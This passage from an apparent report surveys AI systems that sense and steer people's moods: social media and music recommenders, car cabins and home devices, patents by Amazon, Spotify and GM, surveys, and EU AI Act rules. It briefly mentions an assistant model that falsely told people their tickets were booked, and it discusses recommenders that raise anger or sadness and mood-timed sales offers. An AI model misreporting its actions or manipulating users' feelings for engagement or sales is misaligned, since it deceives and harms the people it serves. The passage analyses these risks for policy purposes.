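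These effects may mostly reflect a reaction to a single post, because the extension placed each survey just after the spot where it had added or removed one. That would explain why adding 11 posts a day had as much effect as moving 85 down. At the end of the week, the groups didn't differ significantly in the emotions they remembered having on social media. But people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt about two and a half points colder. The passing anger may have affected people's opinions, although the posts' arguments could also have done so.

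About three quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. A feed can evidently change people's feelings without their noticing, which matters for definitions of manipulation that require the influence to be hidden.

The changes had no significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to show that a company could remove the hostile posts without losing engagement. People shown more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and people shown fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. If differences of that size are real, a company with millions of users would soon detect them and might well act on them.

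*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that looked at lasting effects. Some of its 9,386 participants saw one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The rankings favoured content such as constructive posts and reliable news. They slightly reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties but had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the sites. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own account, suggests that news about the other side may be a bit depressing. The browser extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so people who mostly used their phones had little exposure to them.

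Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed both increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in opinion benefited the algorithm.

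### Sad songs by choice and by recommendation

These field experiments are about social media, and the strongest emotions in them came from politics. People often seek out sad songs, unlike insults. To find out whether a music service makes its listeners sad, researchers have to separate the songs listeners chose from those the service then played.

The service could easily misread its own records. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 listeners have had a bad week. They choose the brooding playlist today and will listen for 55 minutes tomorrow, whichever playlist they hear today, because they are staying in. The other 900 choose the calming playlist and will listen for 40 minutes tomorrow, also regardless of today's playlist. The records will show 15 more minutes of listening after the brooding playlist, although neither playlist changed how long anyone listened. A program that learned only from these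 records would start recommending brooding songs to the 900 people who were fine. If those songs lowered their moods, the company would have made people sad because its program treated a correlation as an effect.

Liwen Liu's review found that listening to music while brooding tends to go with worse mental health. A critic might make the reverse mistake of blaming the service for this when its listeners were already unhappy. But when a woman plays one sad song after a break-up and the service chooses the next forty, her choice doesn't excuse everything the service plays.

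An experiment could separate the two explanations. Whenever a listener picked a sad song, the service would randomly continue with similar songs, move gradually to lighter ones, or stop and ask what she would like. It would then ask about her mood that evening and the next day. If people felt equally bad in all three groups, their mood probably came first. If they felt worse only in the group that heard more sad songs, the recommendations would be the cause. The service would also have to compare listening times, because the playlist example is realistic only if the same songs both worsen people's moods and keep them listening.

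### From feeds to cars and homes

A car or home that plays music or video from a service trained on engagement takes on the service's incentives. These are probably weaker in a car than in a living room, where a longer session is always possible. A commuter whose drive takes 25 minutes can't listen for 55, however sad she is, so a program can gain only by filling more of the drive or by affecting what she plays after she gets home.

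A program can raise anger by promoting hostile posts, but a music playlist gives it little hostile material to promote. News, podcasts and talk radio are closer to what the field experiments tested, and an angry driver is more dangerous than an angry person at home.

Unlike systems that choose content, systems that control lights and heating are rarely rewarded for engagement. A lamp, for example, produces no clicks or advertising revenue. A program that controls lamps could learn from how often people override it, but this would reward settings that people don't notice or can't be bothered to change as much as settings they like.

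A lamp could end up being rewarded for engagement if a company trained it together with a television. If people watched longer after the lights dimmed in the evening, the program controlling the lights would learn to dim them, whether viewers were relaxed or just too drowsy to get up.

Karas and colleagues propose rewarding a car for its passengers' long-term wellbeing. A long planning horizon would then become an advantage, because the program would lose points for sadness that appeared only the next day. The car would still need to measure wellbeing, probably by asking passengers how they felt. A talking assistant might then learn to get better answers without making passengers feel better, as the model did when it falsely told people that their tickets were booked.

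## What products, patents and user surveys show

Much of what companies have published about homes and cars that try to change people's moods describes demonstrations, research projects and patents. Several products on sale have either changed the surroundings without sensing how anyone felt, or sensed a person's state without changing the surroundings.

TNW's *Your future home wants to read your mood* (2022) describes products for both homes and cars. Philips Hue lamps have preset scenes such as "relax" and "focus", and can synchronise with a television. Drivers of Kia's EV6 can choose a colour for the cabin lights to suit how they feel. Users judge their own mood when they choose these settings, so software can't misread it.

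Amazon's Halo wristband sensed emotion but did not try to change it. Its Tone feature rated the energy and positivity in the wearer's voice, so she could see, for example, whether a stressful day at work affected how she talked to her family. This is close to the safeguard Picard proposed in 1995, a computer that shows people what it is reading. Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023.

### Carmakers' demonstrations

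In July 2019, Jaguar Land Rover (2019) announced that it was researching a system that would sense a driver's mood and try to change it. The car would use a camera and biometric sensors to estimate the mood, then automatically adjust the heating, ventilation, music and lights. It might choose calming colours if the driver seemed stressed, play a favourite playlist if she looked weary and lower the temperature if she yawned. The software would gradually learn her preferences.

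The company was also trialling a version for the back seat, with a camera in the headrest. If a passenger looked tired, the car could dim the lights, tint the windows and raise the temperature to help them sleep, whereas it would lower the temperature for a tired driver.

The announcement gives no launch date or test results. It doesn't mention whether the feature would be on by default or where the camera's images would go. It cites reports that 74% of people feel stressed or overwhelmed every day, but that doesn't show they want their cars to respond.

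Such research is easy to mistake for a product. *In cars (are we really safest of all?)* (McStay and Urquhart, 2022) lists Jaguar among the carmakers that have deployed systems for tracking emotion. But the only monitor that Jaguar Land Rover described as available on its cars in 2019 detected drowsiness and advised the driver to take a break. Suppliers' figures can also mislead. *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems* (Doerfler and Stark, 2024) reports that over 450 million cars contain technology from Cerence, which makes voice assistants, but a car that understands spoken commands doesn't necessarily detect emotion.

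Besides releasing scents, Hyundai's 2017 concept cabin could move the seat upright when the driver's posture suggested she was losing focus, or massage her back if she seemed irritated, according to The Truth About Cars. Hyundai Mobis, a parts maker in the same group, has since developed lighting that responds to the driver. According to Supercar Blondie, a popular car site, the system measures heart rate and blinking through cameras and sensors in the steering wheel, and can produce 64 lighting patterns. The lights turn red if it detects stress and green if it doesn't.

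Red is an odd colour for calming people, so the light probably works better as a warning. But drivers in the BMW experiment by Hassib and colleagues took an orange light on a timer as criticism, and drivers could easily take a red light the same way.

Antolin, which makes car interiors, has a research project called Genius. Automotive Interiors World reports that its sensors would assess the occupants' emotional and cognitive state, and the car would automatically change the light, sound or smell.

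### The Tsinghua cabin laboratory

On 11 June 2026, journalists visited a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing where researchers are developing a car cabin that responds to emotion without waiting for a request. In Sina's *未来的AI座舱能治“路怒”？* (2026), Li Bingxian, a doctoral student at the university, describes how it works. If the driver is relaxed, the cabin suggests music or a film. If a traffic jam or another car cutting in upsets her, it tries to soothe her with its voice and coloured light. If she is very agitated or close to road rage, it speaks to her less to avoid making things worse.

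The last rule is sensible because a furious driver may not want a conversation with her car, and if the software wrongly classes a calm driver as furious, she just gets a quieter car. Suggesting a film to a relaxed driver is harder to defend as a safety measure, and makes sense only when the car is parked or driving itself. She has no bad mood to relieve, so this is ordinary content recommendation timed by an emotion detector.

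*给汽车装上“情绪雷达” 中国团队打造新一代AI座舱* (杜, 李 and 贾, 2026), a second news report on the visit, describes students driving in a simulated cabin while equipment recorded their brain activity, skin conductance and heart-rate variability. Commuters are unlikely to wear scalp electrodes every day, so a car for the public would probably have to work with fewer signals. Li said there had been some early attempts to apply the research, but wide use on the road was still some way off. Neither report gives results on whether the cabin calms drivers.

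### What the patents cover

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and its numbered claims define what the patent covers. Companies patent many ideas that they never sell, so a patent is evidence of what a company thought worth protecting but only weak evidence of what its products do.

Amazon's patent *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users* covers choosing content based on a user's emotions. In the first claim, a speaker device picks up a user's voice and creates three tags, which record that several people are present, that the user has a sore throat and that she is excited. It sends the tags and the voice data to a server, which selects audio content that has all three as targeting criteria. In a broader claim, which doesn't specify a sore throat or excitement, the system determines the user's state from her voice, scores at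 least two pieces of content using their targeting criteria, and plays the one with the higher score.

The Osaka formula by Yamauchi and colleagues also picks the option with the highest score, but it scores each action by the feeling that should follow. Amazon's independent patent claims cover selecting content for a person's current mood, which a seller could do without changing that mood. They contain no target mood and no step that checks how the user feels afterwards.

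Klemchuk's *Amazon Files New Patent to Detect Emotions* quotes the patent as giving "audio advertisements or prompts" as examples of the content, though it doesn't have to be advertising. In an example described in *Amazon Files for Patent to Detect User Illness and Emotional State*, a user coughs while telling Alexa that she is hungry. Alexa suggests a recipe for chicken soup and, when the user declines, offers to order cough drops for delivery within an hour. Many people with a cold would welcome the offer. A similar response to someone who sounded lonely would be more troubling and more likely to be mistaken, because a cough is better evidence of a cold than a tone of voice is of loneliness.

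Amazon has done some research on detecting emotion with Alexa. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that the team was starting with frustration and that emotion was hard to detect from across a room. The article, *Amazon's Alexa wants to learn more about your feelings*, mentions longer conversations with Alexa as a possible benefit, which would also count as higher engagement.

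Spotify applied for a patent on using speech to choose content in February 2018 and received it in January 2021. The abstract of *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021) describes software that analyses a person's words and the background noise to work out what they would like to hear. One of the patent's classification codes is for estimating emotional state from speech, though the abstract doesn't mention emotion. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* quotes the patent as listing "emotional state, gender, age, or accent" among the attributes the software could infer.

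Access Now (2021), a digital rights group, told Spotify's chief executive in a letter that the technology was dangerous and that the company should abandon it. The group objected to emotional manipulation and questioned whether emotion recognition works. Both objections can be right, because a company could use a poor estimate of someone's mood to choose what she hears. A month later, the privacy organisation EPIC (2021) and a coalition that included more than 100 recording artists asked Spotify to promise publicly not to explore the idea. Spotify had said that it hadn't implemented the technology and had "no plans" to do so, but this didn't rule out using it later.

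General Motors' patent application US20250222937A1 comes closer to the full closed loop, though the patent office may still refuse it. According to GreyB's *What If Your Car Could Feel Your Mood?*, a program would use data from cameras, microphones and bodily sensors to classify the occupant's emotion as positive or negative. The car would then adjust the lights, music, temperature, scent or seat massage.

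A program with only those two classes would treat a sad driver and a furious one alike, although they may need different music. GreyB also writes that the car could either match the person's mood or improve it. The system would ask for approval before adjusting anything, as the commuter's car did when it offered her a slower playlist.

GM has applied for patents on other uses of emotion. Motor1's *GM Patented an Anti Road-Rage System* describes sensors that assess the mental state of the people in the car and may let the car take over some of the driving. A later filing by Ji'an, Hada and colleagues (2026) covers an in-car trivia game that estimates players' emotions from their voices. By contrast, GM has announced an assistant that would, with permission, recommend a place for dinner based on the driver's past preferences and routes. It could do this without detecting the driver's emotions.

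Other filings address problems raised in earlier sections. *Method and apparatus for vehicular adaptation to driver state*, a Ford patent application (Miloser, 2018), describes a car that looks for a response someone has set up in advance for the detected emotion. If the driver set it up, she has chosen the target mood herself. *Generating Personalized Audio Content Based On Mood* describes playing different audio to two people in a car, based on each person's emotional state. A passenger could then avoid hearing the driver's calming music, at least if both wore earbuds.

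Lin, Petersen and colleagues patented a system that uses scent to change a driver's mood (*Machine learning for olfactory mood alteration*, 2018). They compare emotionally disturbed driving with drunk driving as a cause of accidents. A Huawei patent describes a system that would adjust the cabin lights according to heart rate (autoevolution, *Tech giant invents system to adjust car ambient lights when you're angry*).

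These patent filings mostly describe either changing a person's mood or choosing content to suit it. In the case with the warranty offer, the car did both, calming the driver and then showing her the offer. Google Patents lists an older application, *Targeting Advertisements Based on Emotion* (2012), as abandoned, but a company can drop an application and still use the idea.

### Where the data go

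McStay and Urquhart interviewed 13 specialists in cars, emotion recognition, privacy, insurance and policy between March and July 2020. Five of them were working on P7014, a technical standard for the ethics of machines that simulate empathy, so the group had probably thought about the risks more than most engineers. None of the 13 is listed as a carmaker's employee.

The industry usually answered privacy concerns by saying that the car senses emotion but doesn't store the data. McStay and Urquhart point out that information can remain after the measurements are gone. If a car detects tiredness and suggests lively music, it may delete the data on the driver's face and heart rate at once but keep a record of the suggestion. If such a record showed that a car had offered calming music on 17 of a woman's last 20 journeys home and on none of her journeys to work, anyone who read it could guess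 that her job or the evening traffic upsets her.

A company can also estimate emotion without a camera, from how someone drives, and rules that cover only faces and heartbeats would not apply to this. Gawain Morrison, who founded the emotion-sensing company Sensum, gave the example of hard revving on a flat, empty road, which might count as aggressive driving.

Insurers are an obvious market for such estimates. Duncan Minty, a consultant on insurance ethics, said that an insurer can tolerate some errors about individuals when setting prices for a large group, but needs greater accuracy to reject a particular claim. Insurers could therefore profit from an inaccurate emotion detector while treating many drivers unfairly. Minty also said that most carmakers have their own insurance company, so the data might never have to leave the corporate group.

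Gary Burnett, an academic who studies how people use cars, thought carmakers' reluctance to share data with outsiders would partly protect privacy. But he expected them to use the data themselves for marketing and product development. Carmakers have spent heavily on sensors that monitor drivers and want a return. Safety is the easiest reason to give for installing them, especially where the law requires driver monitoring, and carmakers can later use the same camera for other purposes.

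The table compares what published descriptions reveal about systems that sense a person's state.

| System | Status | Senses | Changes | Asks first? | Where the data go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Halo Tone | Sold, then discontinued | Voice | Nothing | Not applicable | Analysed on the user's phone, then deleted |
| Jaguar Land Rover mood detection | Research, 2019 | Face and other bodily signals | Climate, music, light | No | Not stated |
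| Hyundai Mobis lighting | Developed, sale not documented | Heart rate, blinking | Light | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tsinghua cabin | Research, 2026 | Brain activity, skin conductance, heart rate | Voice, light, media | Suggests media, otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| GM emotion detection | Patent application | Face, voice, bodily signals | Climate, music, light, scent, seat | Yes | Stays in the car |
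| Amazon voice patent | Patent | Voice | Audio content | No | To a server |

GM's application proposes processing the data in the car, the opposite of the approach in Amazon's voice patent. This reduces the risk that someone will steal the data from a server, but the car could still use the result to choose an advertisement.

Whether a company keeps its promises about data also depends on who owns it. Boris Veldhuijzen van Zanten, the founder of TNW, told the publication that he would love a home or car that read his mood and put on soft lights when he felt down. He also worried that a larger corporation might buy a start-up he trusted and get his data.

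### Selling to a detected mood

These products, patents and studies include no documented case of a home or car detecting someone's mood and using it to sell them something. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because interviewees told McStay and Urquhart that the car industry is highly secretive, and a driver who saw an advertisement after a stressful junction could not tell why it appeared.

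Some companies already sell advertising by mood without detecting how anyone feels. SiriusXM Media's *Your Mood Targeting Guide for In-Tune Audio Campaigns* offers advertisers 18.9 million listeners in a "relaxed" mood and 9.8 million in a "soothing" one. The company calls this contextual targeting, because it relies on the music playing. The method is crude, since a father playing soothing music to a screaming baby would presumably be counted as calm. But it needs no camera, and SiriusXM Media promotes it as a way to avoid problems with privacy laws.

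Suppliers and marketers expect to go further. Smart Eye's *Interior sensing for enhanced mobility experiences* proposes that a car could refine its recommendations by observing passengers' emotional reactions to music, video and "concierge offerings". It also promises an environment that lifts passengers' moods, and this would rely on the same sensors. Marketing executives interviewed for The Conversation's *Shhhh, they're listening* expected to profile customers by voice within a decade or so.

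Morrison told McStay and Urquhart that cars with sensors would lead to in-cabin retail as well as better safety. He thought the best companies would let passengers opt out of being sold to, perhaps for a 10% higher fare. On a £20 ride, a passenger would pay £2 more to stop her mood being used to sell her things, and people who can't spare £2 would have much less choice.

A helpful service can also involve a sale. A Tsinghua researcher, Wu Ruiyi, told 杜 and colleagues that a future cabin might order the driver a coffee on the way to work. This is a convenience if the driver has asked the car to do it whenever she looks tired, but it is much closer to the offer case if the car chooses the café that pays the most commission and orders when she is least likely to object.

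### What people say about it

The most detailed evidence on public opinion comes from a British project led by Andrew McStay. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports on ten online focus groups held in 2021 with 46 people. These included separate groups for older, younger and disabled people and for members of ethnic minorities. A moderator led participants through a story about machines that read emotion, in settings that included a home assistant, a music service and a hire car. Participants usually had to accept or reject what the technology offered, and then saw a good outcome and a bad one.

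Participants raised manipulation mainly in two other settings, social media and a toy dinosaur that responds to a child's face and voice. They may have found homes and cars less threatening, but the stories also differed. The social media story contained a faked video and conspiracy theories, and the toy's packaging promised recommendations for the maker's other products. One older man, Ron, suspected that the toy would notice a child struggling to read and then push a product to fix the problem. A hire car that offered warranties to calm drivers might have raised the same suspicion.

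The researchers tried to avoid frightening people, but some of the moderator's questions were leading. After asking about Facebook's profiling, the moderator asked whether the emotional component would "make it worse". The moderator also asked about possible benefits, but did not ask in that passage whether the emotional component would make things better.

People's reactions also varied with how they encountered the technology. Theo, who had worked with emotion profiling, said that a clip of dancing polar bears would make him laugh and feel happy. Later he objected that human emotion is "not supposed to be manipulated by someone else". Someone can enjoy a clip and still resent the reason for showing it, but a company that recorded only whether Theo laughed would count the clip as a success.

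After the groups, the researchers had the polling company ICM survey 2,068 British adults online between 29 June and 1 July 2022. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and through toys. According to UK Data Service (2023), which holds the data, the survey had 38 questions on ten uses of the technology, including transport, and tested both positive and negative statements. In the introduction, respondents were asked for their opinions on "technologies that try to measure and understand emotions". This wording mentions measuring emotions but not changing them, so someone who accepts a camera that notices stress might still object to a car that tries to remove it.

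Only two of the ten uses dealt with manipulation, and neither involved a car. The survey therefore can't show how much less people would accept a cabin camera that chose advertisements than one that prevented crashes. Researchers could measure the difference by describing the same camera to everyone and randomly varying its purpose. Ken Bell, who was also working on P7014, made a similar distinction when McStay and Urquhart interviewed him. He separated "nudging", which benefits the person the car senses, from "sludging", which manipulates her for the benefit of the system's owner.

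Even the safety case didn't persuade Seth Grimes, a consultant on emotion recognition. He called the idea of detecting road rage "dumb" and described it as a solution in search of a market.

Attitudes to AI in cars also differ between countries. Gopal (2024), in *MHP study on AI in automotive industry offers consumer insights*, describes a survey of 4,700 people in China, the United States and five European countries. The Digital Insider's *Western drivers remain sceptical of in-vehicle AI*, which appears to cover the same survey, reports that 48% of respondents in China and 23% in Europe saw in-car AI mainly as an opportunity. Another 39% of Europeans thought the opportunities and risks about equal, and 24% thought the risks greater. These figures concern in-car AI generally. Respondents may have been thinking of automatic braking or voice control, so the figures are a poor guide to whether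 Chinese drivers would welcome a car that monitors their faces.

People's survey answers may also differ from what they do with a car they own. Carmakers could measure this by recording how many owners use a mood feature and how many switch it off, but the results would depend heavily on the default setting. If the feature came switched on and 90% of owners left it on, many of them might never have found the menu. Usage would be better evidence if the feature came switched off, because the owners who turned it on, say 30%, would have chosen it. A carmaker could then ask how many of them still wanted it after a year.

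## What European law allows and forbids

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with emotion recognition by name. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It gives duties to the provider, usually the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A lawyer checking a car or speaker would first ask whether it recognises emotion in the Act's sense, then whether the Act bans it, and then what the provider and deployer have to do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, answer some of these questions. Like the Commission's other guidelines on the Act, they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act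 means.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data are biometric only if they can identify a person or confirm that person's identity. The AI Act drops that condition, so a driver's heart rate counts as biometric data even if nobody could identify her from it.

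The most detailed explanation is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. The July guidelines refer readers to this explanation, so companies already have to follow rules whose central term the Commission has explained only in draft.

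According to the draft, biometric data can come from the voice, face, gait, eye movements, heartbeat or brain activity. It can also come from keystrokes and "click patterns", meaning the rhythm and pressure of a person's movements. A service that guesses a listener's mood from which songs she plays and skips uses none of these, so it falls outside the definition. It would probably fall inside if it also measured how hard she pressed the skip button.

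Driving style could also count, since the draft covers people's distinctive movements and motor skills as they perform a task. If so, a carmaker couldn't avoid the rules by estimating anger from how someone uses the pedals instead of from their face. Typed text doesn't count, so a smart speaker that converted speech into text and inferred sadness from the words alone might be exempt, but not one that also used the tone of voice.

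The draft interprets "emotions" broadly and warns companies against avoiding the term by calling anger an "attitude". But the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so a camera that detects a driver falling asleep is not an emotion recognition system unless it is also used to detect irritation. Software that detects a smile is also outside the definition unless it uses the smile to infer that someone is pleased.

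Stress, which the commuter's car detects, is on neither list. It probably counts as an emotion, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat general monitoring of stress at work as banned by the Act.

The draft gives the example of a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from her voice and heart rate and suggests ways to improve that mood. The draft classifies this as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the result. Amazon's Halo wristband would probably have counted too.

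A program like the Affective DJ is harder to classify because it learns what songs lower skin conductance without naming an emotion. Its maker could argue that it infers nothing about feelings. That argument would be hard to defend if the advertisements promised to calm people down, since a system's purpose under the Act depends partly on how the provider promotes it.

### The ban at work and in education

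Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. A delivery company may not use cameras in its vans to detect boredom or resentment in its couriers, but the ban would not stop it from using software to detect the same feelings in their text messages.

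An employer might invoke the safety exception to detect anger in van drivers, on the grounds that angry drivers cause crashes. Under the 2025 guidelines, the exception is narrow. It covers the protection of life and health but not property, and it excludes systems that look for burnout or general stress.

Detecting road rage is closer to protecting life than either of those. The employer would still struggle to show that the system was necessary, because most of the experiments on drivers found no clear link between improving their mood and improving their driving. Detecting fatigue would do more for road safety, and it would carry less legal risk because it isn't emotion recognition and needs no exception.

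An employer that qualified for the exception would also have to use the van's readings only for safety, not to decide which couriers to reprimand.

### The ban on manipulation

The workplace ban doesn't help a private driver whose car calms her and then offers her a warranty. Article 5(1)(a), which also took effect in February 2025, might. It covers every kind of AI system, with or without biometric data, but a regulator would have to establish all of the following:

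- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to that person, to someone else or to a group.

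Audible music isn't subliminal, though a change in the dashboard light too faint to notice might be. The regulator would more likely argue that the music was purposefully manipulative. The 2025 guidelines support this, since one of their examples is an AI system that uses background sound or images to alter people's moods, for instance by making them anxious, to the point where their behaviour causes significant harm. The guidelines also say that a system can learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, which would cover a program that learned by itself which songs sell warranties.

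It would be harder to show that the music impaired the driver's judgment. Being calm may even improve judgment, and the experimental evidence that moods change purchases is limited.

Proving that the timing of an offer changed a particular driver's decision is also difficult. In the earlier example, timing offers by mood raised the share of drivers who accepted from 2% to 2.06%. Out of every 206 buyers, 200 would have bought anyway, so the chance that any particular buyer was one of the other six is about 3%. The company's own test could prove that the timing caused sales, but it couldn't identify the buyers whose decisions changed.

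Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove. If the warranty costs €300 and is worthless, few people would call one driver's loss significant harm. But the ban also covers harm to a group, and the 60,000 extra sales a year in that example would cost drivers €18 million. A regulator could argue that this is significant harm to drivers as a group. A company would reply that many small losses aren't the same as one large one. The Act's wording doesn't clearly favour either side.

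The harm would be clearer if a car soothed a driver just after she saw a brake warning, and she drove on and crashed. Psychological harm also counts, so a speaker that persuaded a lonely user to stop seeing friends could break the ban. A company that made people sadder without affecting their decisions would not break it. Most philosophical definitions of manipulation don't require harm, so a system can be manipulative in the ordinary sense and still be lawful under Article 5(1)(a).

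Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. A speaker that exploited a child's attachment to it could come under this ban. A passing mood is not a listed vulnerability, so a speaker that exploited an adult's bad day could not, unless it also exploited, for example, the adult's poverty or disability.

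The maximum fine for breaking any of these bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Strict duties will apply to emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban. In its July guidelines, the European Commission treats every permitted system as high-risk. In the draft guidelines from May, the Commission gives the technology's intrusiveness and limited reliability as reasons for concern, and notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

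The draft leaves open an exemption under Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The July guidelines mention no such exemption for emotion recognition. This difference may matter little in practice, because systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, and it is hard to see how software could judge a driver's mood without doing that.

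Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and build in logging. They must also design the system so that people can override or stop it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, and the choice of measure matters because a detector can have high overall accuracy even if most of its alarms are false.

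Companies originally had to meet these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. One reason was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

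The missing standards are a particular problem for makers of mood systems. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III can assess their own compliance, but providers of biometric systems, including emotion recognition, can do so only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, an independent body must assess the system, which will take time and money.

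Systems already on the market by December 2027 may escape these duties for years. Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules apply to an older high-risk system only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that a company that has lawfully sold even one unit by the December 2027 date can go on selling others of the same type and model. A mood system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for the seven years or so that a car model lasts.

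Because cars now receive software updates, the exemption for older systems will depend heavily on what counts as a significant change. Changing the target mood from "calm" to "ready to buy" would matter more to the driver than a new camera, but a carmaker could call it a change of settings. The exemption doesn't apply to the bans in Article 5.

### The special regime for vehicles

Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempts some AI systems in vehicles from nearly all of the Act. The exemption covers systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), mainly safety components of products that need outside approval, if the product comes under a law listed in Section B of Annex I. Those laws include the EU's rules on approving motor vehicles. The EU is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules for vehicles.

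A system that plays music to make driving more pleasant isn't a safety component. The 2026 amendment defines a safety function as preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and its introduction excludes systems meant solely for assistance or convenience. The music system is instead high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, so the exemption doesn't apply and the carmaker has to meet all the duties.

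A carmaker might instead describe the same system as a way to prevent crashes caused by road rage. The system would then look like a safety component. If it is high-risk under Article 6(1), a literal reading of Article 2(2) would exempt it from the high-risk duties, the duty to inform people and even the bans. But it would still be an emotion recognition system under Annex III, and Article 2(2) doesn't state what happens when a system falls under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. A court could reasonably reject the literal reading, because the emotion recognition rules protect privacy and other rights that vehicle safety law was not written to protect. Until a court does, carmakers have a reason to present mood steering as a safety feature, as many researchers already do.

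The law also requires some monitoring of drivers. Since July 2024, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required every new car, van, lorry and bus to have a system that warns drowsy or inattentive drivers. Since July 2026, it has also required one that warns distracted drivers. These systems may keep only the data they need, must delete it immediately after processing and may never make it available to third parties. A recital, which explains the law's purpose but isn't a rule, adds that the systems should work without biometric information, including facial recognition.

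A carmaker therefore can't save the drowsiness system's data and analyse them for signs of irritation. If it ran a separate mood program on images from the same camera, it would need a separate legal basis under data protection law, because the one for the mandatory warnings would not cover that program.

### The duty to inform people

The high-risk duties are a year away, but one rule on emotion recognition already applies outside work and school. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to inform the people whom an emotion recognition system observes. According to the European Commission's July guidelines, this duty extends to children and applies whether the software analyses people live or from a recording. It also applies to older systems.

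The deployer has to give the notice no later than the first exposure. The notice can be written, spoken or a standard icon, as long as it is clear and meets any applicable accessibility rules. In one of the Commission's examples, a player learns from a pop-up before a computer game that the game records her face and captures her emotions.

The notice doesn't have to state the system's purpose. A taxi company could put up a sign reading "This vehicle recognises emotions" and comply, whether it used the results to choose music or to time advertisements. Susser and colleagues would find this inadequate. The deployer also doesn't have to tell people that the system will try to change their mood, or offer them a way to refuse.

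Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but a passenger who doesn't know about the camera is unlikely to do so.

### Guests and passengers in private cars and homes

Suppose the commuter gives a colleague a lift in her own car, which reads faces. She is using the car privately, so she isn't a deployer, and the Act doesn't require her to tell him about the camera. The carmaker is the provider, and Article 50(3) places no duty on providers either. Unless the carmaker is also a deployer, nobody has to inform the colleague or the commuter.

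Under the July guidelines, one company can be both provider and deployer. The guidelines describe a deployer as someone who takes responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over its operation. A carmaker that switches the mood feature on by default, sets the target mood and adjusts it remotely has arguably made these decisions itself. If the feature comes switched off, and the owner turns it on and chooses the target, the owner has made them.

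Companies can reasonably counter that they sell products and their customers use them. The guidelines describe a company that offers a chatbot to the public simply as a provider. If running an online service were enough to make a company a deployer, nearly every provider of consumer AI would be one, and the Act's distinction between the two would mean much less.

Whether a carmaker counts as a deployer probably depends on whose purposes the system serves. A carmaker that uses a driver's mood to time its own offers is using the system for its own business, as a deployer does. If the system only plays music that the driver has asked for, the carmaker has a much stronger case that it is not a deployer. This reading would at least place the deployer's duty on the companies whose passengers have most to worry about, but no court has confirmed it.

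The system in General Motors' patent application would ask permission and keep the data in the car. These are good features, but they make GM less likely to count as a deployer, and so make it less likely that anyone would have to tell a passenger about the sensors.

The Act avoids this gap for chatbots, because Article 50(1) requires providers to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A guest who talks to a family's speaker therefore has a right to learn that it is a machine, but perhaps not that it is assessing her mood. Giving providers a similar duty for emotion recognition would close the gap, and carmakers could meet it at very little cost by showing a message on the dashboard when the car starts.

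### Five cases

The table shows how these rules apply to five systems, assuming that none breaks the ban on manipulation and that the cars' systems are not safety components.

| System | Emotion recognition? | Banned? | High-risk duties from December 2027? | Who must inform people under Article 50(3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car that plays calming music to a stressed driver | Yes | No | Yes | The carmaker if it is also a deployer, otherwise nobody |
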